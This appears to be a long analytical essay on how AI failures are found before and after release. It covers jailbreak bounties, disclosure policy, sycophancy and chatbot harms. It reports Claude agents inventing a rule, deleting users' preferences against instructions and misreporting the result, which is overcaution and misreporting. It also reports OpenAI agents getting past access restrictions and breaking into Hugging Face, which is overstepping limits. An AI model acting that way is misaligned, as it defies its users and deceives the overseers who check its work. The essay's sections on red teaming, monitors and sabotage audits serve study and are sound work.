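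Academics want publishable results and tend to study whole classes of weakness. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) credits outside researchers with finding that safeguards were vulnerable in languages with little digital text, and that customers could remove them through the developers' fine-tuning services.

Some jailbreakers compete for prizes in contests, often with the developers' approval. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run contests on its Arena platform since September 2024. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that its community grew to about 15,000 people and that its best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. In October 2026 the company opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Entrants try to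 hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user, by planting text where the agents will read it.

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws, and software companies ran such programs long before chatbots existed. OpenAI now offers up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

Someone who finds a jailbreak can also use it for harm or sell it to someone who will, and the developer learns nothing from jailbreaks that people keep to themselves. Developers offer bounties partly to make reporting a jailbreak more rewarding than using or selling it.

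### From a finding to a repair

Someone who finds a flaw and wants to help must first report it to the right people. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, security flaws in its systems go through one channel and jailbreaks go to a separate email address, and reports should include enough detail to replicate the problem. The developer then repeats the attack, judges how serious it is and changes its safeguards. It can also keep the attack as a permanent test, as OpenAI did when it checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing. Ideally, any publication comes after these steps.

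Judging severity can be the hardest step. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off the model for everyone until 1 July.

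Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) presents the finding as minor. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties who said she was the only external expert to have read the report, denied that the report described a jailbreak. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports her view that the model had done standard defensive work. It also reports that more than a hundred security experts wanted the controls lifted.

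Anthropic fixed the bypass anyway by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, one of the models it had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. The fix therefore restored the intended limits on Fable 5 but left this particular information available. Users had lost access to a model for 19 days because of a finding whose importance both Anthropic and an independent expert disputed.

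No agreed scale existed for settling such a dispute. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

1. How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do?
2. For how many different harmful tasks does it work?
3. How little effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
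4. How easily can other people find or obtain it?

The Amazon finding would score low on the first question if Anthropic's comparisons are right, but it might score high on the fourth, since the press described the method within days. The overall score would depend on how the scale weights the answers. It would also depend on who does the scoring, because a developer has an interest in calling jailbreaks of its own models minor. Anthropic has invited academics, industry, civil society and governments to criticize the draft.

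### What the bounties found

Anthropic has published the most detailed results of any such program. It was testing Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen both what a user asks and what the model answers. The prize was for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. An invited group attacked a prototype first, and in February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack an improved version, with both groups trying to extract answers to a fixed list of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives these figures:

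| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | over 3,000 hours in two months | about 3,700 hours in a week |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | 1, plus 1 borderline |
| Money | up to $15,000 offered | $55,000 paid to four winners |

The prototype had survived partly because it was so strict. It refused too many harmless requests to be sold as a product, and it was expensive to run. The improved version refused only slightly more ordinary requests than an unguarded model. No entrant cleared every question against it in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh.

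Entrants in the public challenge had advantages that real attackers would lack, so the table does not show that the improved version was much weaker. An automatic grader told entrants whether an answer contained enough detail, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

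In the challenge, the public took less than a week to find a universal jailbreak, something Anthropic's automated test had not revealed. In that test, the company ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against the model, and the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. An attacker can try again, and if attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and one success is far from a jailbreak that works universally, so the test could not show whether a universal jailbreak existed.

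It was also cheap, as the prizes came to about $15 per hour of work and nearly all the entrants earned nothing. Anthropic could hardly have hired more than 300 skilled testers at that price. But a developer that relies on volunteers has to keep them interested, which is becoming harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

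What a bounty rewards also affects what a developer learns. Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty rewarded only a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Such a method could be enough for someone planning an attack, who may need only one answer.

OpenAI's biology bounties partly met this objection. The company opened the first in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, and a second that autumn for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear ten questions on biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team to clear all ten with several different jailbreaks. For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI again offered $25,000 but asked only five questions. In July 2026, it made the bounty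 a permanent private program and raised the reward to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

The doubled reward could mean that universal jailbreaks have become harder to find, or only that OpenAI wanted more applicants. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts every prompt, answer and finding under a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable here because a working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous in itself. But OpenAI could publish how many people took part, how long they spent and how many succeeded without revealing any methods, as Anthropic did for chemical weapons.

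A bounty's rules can exclude the failures that a developer most needs outsiders to find. OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 that covers abuse of its products and the hijacking of agents. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that a hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. This rule saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which could still hijack 1,000 agents if 10,000 read the same planted text. The program also excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to private campaigns on particular harms.

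### How much harder safeguards have become to defeat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards in partnership with leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested, but that finding them was taking longer. The experts needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later.

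Seven hours is one working day, which would not stop a determined group with its own expert. AISI expects a novice to need far longer. It also cautions that it measures whether the model complies, not whether the answer is accurate or a novice could use it.

The system was still vulnerable to the 10-minute attack even though outsiders had already found and published the flaw it used. For the 7-hour attack, AISI's experts had to invent something new. Much of the improvement may have come from developers fixing flaws that outsiders had already shown them.

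Developers have made this effort selectively. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Xander Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. AISI also found that results differed greatly between companies and that attacks on open-weight models, whose safeguards users can disable, were very fast.

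More capable models do not automatically resist attack better. AISI used data from a public contest run with Gray Swan to compare models' scores on a standard test of ability with their resistance to attack. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into building and testing them. This counts against the claim that discovering failures after release can substitute for internal testing. Outsiders can identify a flaw for very little money, but only the developer can fix it, and the developers with strong safeguards invested heavily to build them.

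A fix at one company can also leave the same weakness in another company's models. In Gray Swan's first contest, entrants jailbroke models from every developer taking part. Jailbreaking the models of companies that had invested most in safeguards took many hours instead of minutes, but entrants usually succeeded within about a day. If a finder reports a shared weakness to only one developer, the others may learn of it only when someone exploits it.

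### What stops people from reporting

In early 2024, many tests that reveal safety flaws in AI models violated the developers' terms of service. Longpre and 22 co-authors reviewed the policies of seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The terms were meant to deter misuse, but they also let a company close a researcher's account, often without explanation or appeal. Longpre's group knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model copied existing work.

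Researchers also feared lawsuits. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims over unauthorised access to a computer, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over breaking technical protections. It was unclear how far either law applied to jailbreaking, and that uncertainty could discourage people. Some researchers chose milder problems to study or shared their results only with friends. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with their research. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out anyone the risks had already deterred, so it cannot show how much research never took place.

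They proposed that developers make two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbor.** The company promises not to sue anyone who researches in good faith and follows its disclosure rules. Researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- **A technical safe harbor.** The company does not close researchers' accounts for such work. It lets universities or nonprofits vet the researchers, or offers an open appeals process that reinstates them.

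One objection to legal protection for researchers is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so anyone who broke the rules would lose it. They also insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic then reserved for themselves. Judging conduct afterwards works better for lawsuits than for decisions about suspending accounts, because a company has to decide immediately whether to keep serving someone who asks about nerve agents. Vetting researchers in advance is therefore very important. Companies also can't protect anyone from criminal charges, so governments would have to provide that protection.

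OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft, although the co-authors thought its scope was still unclear. Since then developers have invited more reports, mostly through programs they control. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted participants free access to a model for testing and lets them report universal jailbreaks at any time. In June 2026 Anthropic added a channel on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

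These programs permit and pay some researchers to test models, which is progress. But the company chooses the subject and often the participants. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 that access programs could favour people with connections to the company, and that they were no substitute for independent access.

AI developers still largely lack a common channel for flaw reports. In 2025 Longpre and co-authors proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, which would send a finder's report to every developer and other party that the flaw might affect. This would address the shared weaknesses that Gray Swan's contest exposed. Non-disclosure agreements are an obstacle, because a tester who has promised OpenAI secrecy cannot freely warn Google of the same flaw. Wider sharing also makes a dangerous method more likely to leak. A trusted intermediary could limit that risk by sending full details only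 to affected developers and a plain warning to everyone else.

### Outside testing without a public release

Developers can learn from outsiders before release, though defenders of early release often treat such learning as a reason to launch. Gray Swan runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their safeguards. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack classifiers that it had not yet deployed publicly. In the February 2025 challenge, Anthropic also let the public attack its new safeguards before relying on them in its products. After the Fable 5 dispute, the company promised US government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

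OpenAI's first two biology bounties, by contrast, opened after their products were in use. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications on 17 July 2025 and stated that the company had already deployed ChatGPT agent, and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) did the same for GPT-5. Both used selected testers and a fixed list of questions, so OpenAI could have run them earlier. Testing after deployment covers the finished product, but it leaves users exposed to any flaw until somebody finds and fixes it.

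Early outside testing is useful only if the developer is willing to act on the results. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's article, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours, and that OpenAI mitigated the reported ones before release. This spared the public some known flaws, but since every round found jailbreaks, there is little reason to think that testers found them all.

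Developers could estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered by having two outside teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 jailbreaks and the other finds 10, with 4 found by both. The second team found a third of the first team's jailbreaks, so it has probably found about a third of all jailbreaks, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 18, leaving about 12. The real number remaining is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. Jailbreaks are also difficult to count, since one method can have many variations. Even a rough estimate would help a developer decide whether to launch or commission another round of searching.

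## Which failures do users miss, misread or notice too late?

The second premise of the argument for release is that users will expose what internal tests miss. This holds best for failures that are offensive and public, such as Grok's praise of Hitler, which anyone who saw it knew at once was wrong. The premise is much weaker when a failure pleases the user, causes harm over months, is in work that nobody reads, or comes from a model that behaves well while people are watching.

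### Failures that users enjoy

The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its launch rated it well, and experiments suggest that this is typical. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. The other person in the conflict may be worse off too, but can't report the model's failure because they never see the conversation.

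Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?*, they screened about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users rated the riskier conversations more highly than the rest. In some categories, ratings fell once users appeared to have acted on what Claude told them, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave favourable ratings.

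Adding users would not help, just as it would not have helped in GPT-4o's trial. The developer has to decide in advance what counts as a failure and then count the cases itself. Sharma's team could do this because it had access to Anthropic's conversations, but users and journalists don't have that access.

### Harms that develop over months

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died after using it for months. She alleged that the service had made him dependent and had failed to respond properly when he expressed suicidal thoughts. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI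 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

| | Character.AI | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| User's death | 28 February 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
| Family's lawsuit | October 2024 | August 2025 |
| Company's first public response | October 2024 | August 2025 |
| New protections for minors | November 2025: end of open-ended chat for under-18s | September 2025: parental controls |
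| Time from death to those protections | about 21 months | about 5½ months |

In both cases the parents learned what was in the conversations only after their child's death. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's own moderation software had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. If that is right, a procedure for acting on those flags would have let the company respond to the danger without a user report.

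These remain allegations. Character Technologies and Google, its co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death. OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, arguing that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

Adam Raine died 13 days before OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o. If his parents are right, the failure already existed in earlier versions of the model, which had caused no comparable outcry, and returning to one of them could not fix it. On the day his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. Microsoft had reported trouble with long Bing sessions two and a half years earlier.

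Users experiencing delusions are even less likely to complain, because they believe the chatbot is telling the truth. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. In May 2025 *Rolling Stone* published accounts of people who had developed spiritual fantasies while using ChatGPT. Much of the information came from their partners and relatives. Three months later, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

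OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With more than 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million.

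The figures count people in apparent distress, not failures by ChatGPT. Many would have been in distress without it, and some may have received good advice from it. OpenAI's tests are more informative about failures. In difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 50% of the time and the October version 97%. Yet the loudest complaint to reach OpenAI in August was that GPT-5 was too cold.

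A lawsuit describes one person in detail but can't show how common the problem is. OpenAI's estimates do give rates, but they don't show whether chatbots are the cause. To learn whether chatbots make suicide or psychosis more common, researchers would have to follow similar people who do and do not use them, probably for years. A developer can act sooner as a precaution, but it would be relying on its own judgment of the risk rather than on users' reports.

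### Faults in work that nobody reads

In late November 2026 several developers claimed that Anthropic's Claude models had sabotaged code they were writing for them. The most detailed claim came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the AI matchmaking company Keeper. He said that Claude had added a rule discarding what members had asked for about a partner's skin tone. Freedom Bunker gives the sequence of events as Keeper reconstructed it from Claude's logs, office messages and code history:

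1. On 15 October an engineer asked Claude to test all the preferences about looks that members had listed, including skin tone.
2. On 20 October Keeper's head of machine learning said to keep every preference unless it reduced accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, its helper agents had set both ethnicity and skin tone aside by default. One of them had called ethnicity a "protected trait".
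3. On 22 October Claude told the engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Hours later its review agent said that a person should decide, but the agent repairing the code deleted them anyway. Claude then reported that it had fixed "two real problems".
4. On 19 November Claude drafted a message saying that every preference was in use. Eleven minutes later it noted that one in seven sampled members had no usable preferences about looks.
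5. On 20 November a different agent applied the same rule to a new task.

Kozloski made the rule public on 27 November, 36 days after the deletion. By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes also lost the preference for blue eyes.

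Members of a matchmaking service could hardly have noticed a fault in its ranking rule, because they see only the people it suggests, and a disappointing suggestion has many possible explanations.

Keeper's staff had a better chance to notice the change because Claude had disclosed it, but nobody was reading closely enough for the disclosure to matter. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, disputed the claim that Claude had acted silently. On 22 October Claude had told the engineer that the fix dropped those preferences, and one line of the code review summary mentioned it. Kozloski answered that nobody had asked for the rule and that only an automated tool had read every line of the code. Keeper ships about a million lines a week, so it produced roughly five million while the rule was in force.

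A crash is obvious to the user, but this program ran normally and did the wrong thing. The maker of an image model, who goes by Astropulse, had a similar complaint about work Claude had done for him: "Tests passed, it all looked good from my side."

### Right about the fault, wrong about the cause

If Keeper's records are accurate, Claude broke an instruction and misreported the result. That does not establish sabotage, which requires an intention to damage the work. Anthropic's spokesman Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He blamed "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task. He added that this also happened outside machine-learning research and in Anthropic's own work, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing TechCrunch.

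Overcaution fits most of Keeper's timeline. One agent invented a rule, another enforced it, and a later one mistook it for an existing policy. Overcaution explains the message of 19 November less well, although an agent that had lost track of what the others did could write a false report without planning to deceive. Anthropic has an interest in the milder explanation, and Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur and critic of AI caution, asked the company for independent audits.

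Some users questioned Claude itself. One got it to write that it had committed "sabotage of that user, full stop", though it added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, argued that such questioning proves nothing, because a model nearly always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was correct. Keeper had logs made at the time, which are much better evidence.

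Kozloski found the rule by asking Neon, a Google model, whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Asking that way makes a yes more likely. An auditor that mistakes one honest change in a thousand for sabotage would also report ten cases in 10,000 honest changes. In a fairer audit, the auditor would not know who wrote each piece of code, would review Claude's work mixed with work by people and other models, and would be asked to look for faults of every kind. The game developer Youssof Al Toukhi blamed Claude for 58 unwanted policies in his product, but his own audit attributed only about 40 of them to AI agents. The rest came from colleagues or from default settings that nobody had finished building.

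Comparisons between models can also mislead. Astropulse posted poor images from a model that Claude had helped build, trained for 24,000 steps, beside good images from a Neon version trained for 4,000. Arbus replied that the Neon session had started from Claude's work, so the two had different starting points.

The suspicion had some basis, because Anthropic had once limited Claude covertly. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it secretly altered prompts or the model's internal activity to limit the model's use for some work on developing advanced language models. It estimated that these measures affected about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company withdrew them after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Willison (2026) quotes a statement that invisible safeguards could be narrower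 and quicker to ship, but that choosing them was "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic now shows users when it diverts a request to another model.

Outsiders learned of those limits from Anthropic's safety report, published on launch day. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that a researcher could never have known whether a particular request was affected. The quick reversal is therefore a success for developer disclosure, but weak evidence that users would have found the limits on their own.

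*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Arbus disclosed that Anthropic had limited some AI research skills when it trained Fable 5.2. When a user gets disappointing machine learning results from Claude, the cause might be that limit, overcaution, an ordinary mistake or a bad instruction, and these can all look the same to the user.

Anthropic has confirmed some earlier complaints about Claude but not others. In August 2024 many users believed that Claude had become less capable, but Anthropic said it had changed nothing and had found no widespread problem (The Decoder, *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*). A year later users complained again, and some suspected Anthropic of deliberately reducing performance. Anthropic confirmed the decline but attributed it to unrelated bugs, which it credited users with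 helping to find (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*). In April 2026, after weeks of complaints, it blamed engineering missteps for a month-long decline in its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*).

Measurements can also raise false alarms. TechDefused describes a benchmark on which Claude's accuracy seemed to fall from 83.3% to 68.3%, but the two runs used different sets of tasks. On the comparable tasks, performance changed only modestly.

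Users in these episodes were better at noticing a decline than at explaining it. The explanation matters because each cause needs a different fix. The developer would have to debug a software bug, train an overcautious model differently, or change the policy behind a deliberate limit. Outsiders can rarely identify the cause without the developer's records. Each false alarm also gives the developer's staff a reason to take the next complaint less seriously.

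### Failures that a model conceals

A model that detects a test may behave better in it. In principle, a model could also hide bad behaviour from users by misbehaving only where it predicts that nobody will check. Users would then see only good behaviour, so they would not discover the problem however many of them used the model.

There is partial evidence that AI models could secretly work against their users. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models, working as autonomous agents, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks during normal work without attracting attention. Upstox adds that the model changed its behaviour when it suspected a test. Simulations show what a model can do under arranged conditions, but they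 do not show that any released model is secretly working against its users.

The lack of public evidence is hard to interpret. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophic outcomes was very low. It was more confident in this conclusion because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents (METR, 2026).

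Those quiet weeks are stronger evidence against sabotage if users would have been likely to notice it. Suppose the initial probability that a model is sabotaging work is 1%. If public use would expose sabotage 90% of the time, a lack of reports lowers that probability to about 0.1%, but only to about 0.9% if public use would expose it 10% of the time. Keeper's rule lasted 36 days although Claude had mentioned it in writing, so the chance of noticing a carefully hidden change may be closer to 10%. METR's reasoning is more convincing for major incidents, which are hard to overlook.

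### Wentworth's case against trial and error

In most engineering, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that humanity will probably survive if this process is enough to align AI, so people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on cases where the process fails. He mentions two well-known cases, a sudden jump in ability that leaves no second attempt and a model that deliberately deceives its makers, but spends most of the essay on simpler ones.

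Failures can go unnoticed when people reward the absence of visible problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. A programmer can do this by fixing a fault or by deleting the message that reports it, which is usually easier. Suppose there are 100 faults, each with a message, and the programmers fix 30 and silence another 60. The dashboard now shows 90% fewer errors, but customers still suffer from 70 faults, and the 60 silenced ones are harder to find than before.

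Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback removes some real faults but also favours faults that people overlook, because people reward answers that look good. This can happen without any deception by the model. OpenAI used user votes both to train GPT-4o and to evaluate it, which partly supports his argument. But the argument is strongest when the developer has no other source of information. If a developer keeps some measurements out of training, they can reveal faults that the training has favoured.

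Problems also go unnoticed, and so unfixed, when nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works and shares the plans without asking whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing it as a generator would not reveal that danger. He compares this with leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people over decades. A short laboratory trial could not have detected that harm, and emotional reliance on chatbots is difficult to study for the same reason.

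Finally, trial and error improves only what people can measure. Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, on the difference between persuading someone to vote for a candidate and helping them work out whether they should. A campaign can try several messages and count the votes each one wins. It can't count how many voters decided wisely, just as a developer can't tell from a thumbs-up whether a chatbot's advice was good.

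Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that it was hard to wipe out the species with 20th-century technology. He thereby concedes that the loop's failures are usually survivable at low levels of ability, which is enough to defend releasing today's chatbots in most cases.

### How far the replies succeed

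A company can learn from one kind of failure after release and miss another. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's flattery in days, but took much longer to respond to delusions and emotional dependency. For chatbots, then, Wentworth is wrong to treat learning from release as something that either works or fails, and it shouldn't be dismissed altogether. But this doesn't answer Wentworth's main concern, because catching most failures after release offers no protection if the company misses the fatal one.

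Another reply is that research can reveal hidden problems. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on models they had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not accuse either of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but with only three saboteurs tested, the audit's true detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. To the extent that this reply succeeds, it supports stricter internal testing, because a developer can run such an audit before release.

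The most direct response to Wentworth is *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 post by the alignment researcher Max Harms. He thinks careful iteration probably could not turn an AI that mostly accepts correction into one that reliably does, but he disputes Wentworth's certainty. He roughly estimates a 25% chance that a jump in ability causes disaster, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that confusion about the goal does. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

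Treating these dangers as independent is a strong assumption. A project competent enough to avoid one may be more likely to avoid the others, and on Harms's own numbers its chance of success could then be as high as 30%. But he is describing an extremely careful project, with readable reasoning, specialists examining the model's internal workings, and traps to catch misbehaviour. Even if he is right, his post doesn't support a company leaving this work to its customers.

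A commenter who sided with Wentworth under the post objected that training selects for what a model outputs, not how it thinks, so a model might learn to write convincing reports of searching its own mind for problems without doing so. Harms replied that repeated and varied tests still provide evidence, as they do when a teacher judges whether a student understands algebra. He is right, but the tests provide less evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested.

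The same commenter conceded that market feedback can work "insofar as a nontrivial fraction of downstream consumers are capable of recognizing problems". Millions of people could recognise what was wrong with Grok's posts about Hitler, but none of Keeper's members could have recognised the rule that discarded their preferences. The engineers who could have recognised it did not read the line that mentioned it.

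## What can outsiders catch when a model fails before release?

Users of GPT-4o, readers of Grok's posts and engineers at Keeper found faults because they could see what the models produced. But in 2026, several models broke into other organisations' computers during training and tests that no user could see. A chatbot does little harm until someone talks to it, but an agent uses tools to run programs, browse the web and send requests to other machines. Developers give agents these tools in training, in tests and when their own staff try out an unreleased model. If an agent gets onto the internet in any of these settings, it can harm people who have never heard of it.

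A model can be more dangerous in a test than in a product. To measure a model's full ability to carry out cyberattacks, developers switch off safeguards they attach to released models and rely on a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to contain it. OpenAI estimated that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack systems outside its task by a factor of more than 100.

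The argument for release is that users will expose failures that tests miss, but a model has no users before release. Postponing the launch doesn't remove the danger if the developer keeps running the model.

### Limited use inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an unreleased model that can work alone on a hard problem for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

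In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. The public benchmark it was working on had a rule that entrants should post to GitHub, and after about an hour the model got past the restrictions on outside access and posted them there. In another case, the model kept trying to obtain other systems' private solutions after a safeguard had blocked its first attempt. Each step in such a run could look acceptable even though OpenAI would not have approved the outcome.

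OpenAI responded in stages:

1. It paused access to the model.
2. It built new evaluations from the incidents.
3. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs.
4. It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a session and can pause it and alert the user.
5. It replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place.
6. It restored limited access and kept monitoring.

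In the replay, the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it had not timed out. The replay was also a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying the same kind of incident.

OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It also called evaluations before deployment essential, so it still holds that discovery after release complements internal testing. But the episode is better evidence for internal rigor than for outside discovery. OpenAI's staff used the model, its monitoring exposed the failures, and it held back wider access until it had worked on them. Limited internal use gave the company one of the main benefits of a release, real tasks that no tester had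 designed, without exposing customers to the model.

The method's main weakness is its small scale. Suppose 50 employees each run two long sessions a week for four weeks. If none of those 400 sessions goes wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.75% by the rule of three, or about one session in 133. Employees will also use the model in fewer ways than the public would.

Outsiders did see one of the failures, a GitHub submission. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other entrants had already read it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. The entrants found it useful and had no way of knowing that the model had broken an instruction by posting it.

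### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day it published that post, OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test. The model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so no launch would have given users a chance to find its faults. OpenAI gives these dates in the technical report that it published on 26 August:

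| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 before |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the test, which they allowed to continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | A further alert led OpenAI to take a compromised system offline | 6 before |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | 4 before |
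| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | 5 after |
| 19 July | Another alert reached OpenAI's security staff | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible | 9 after |
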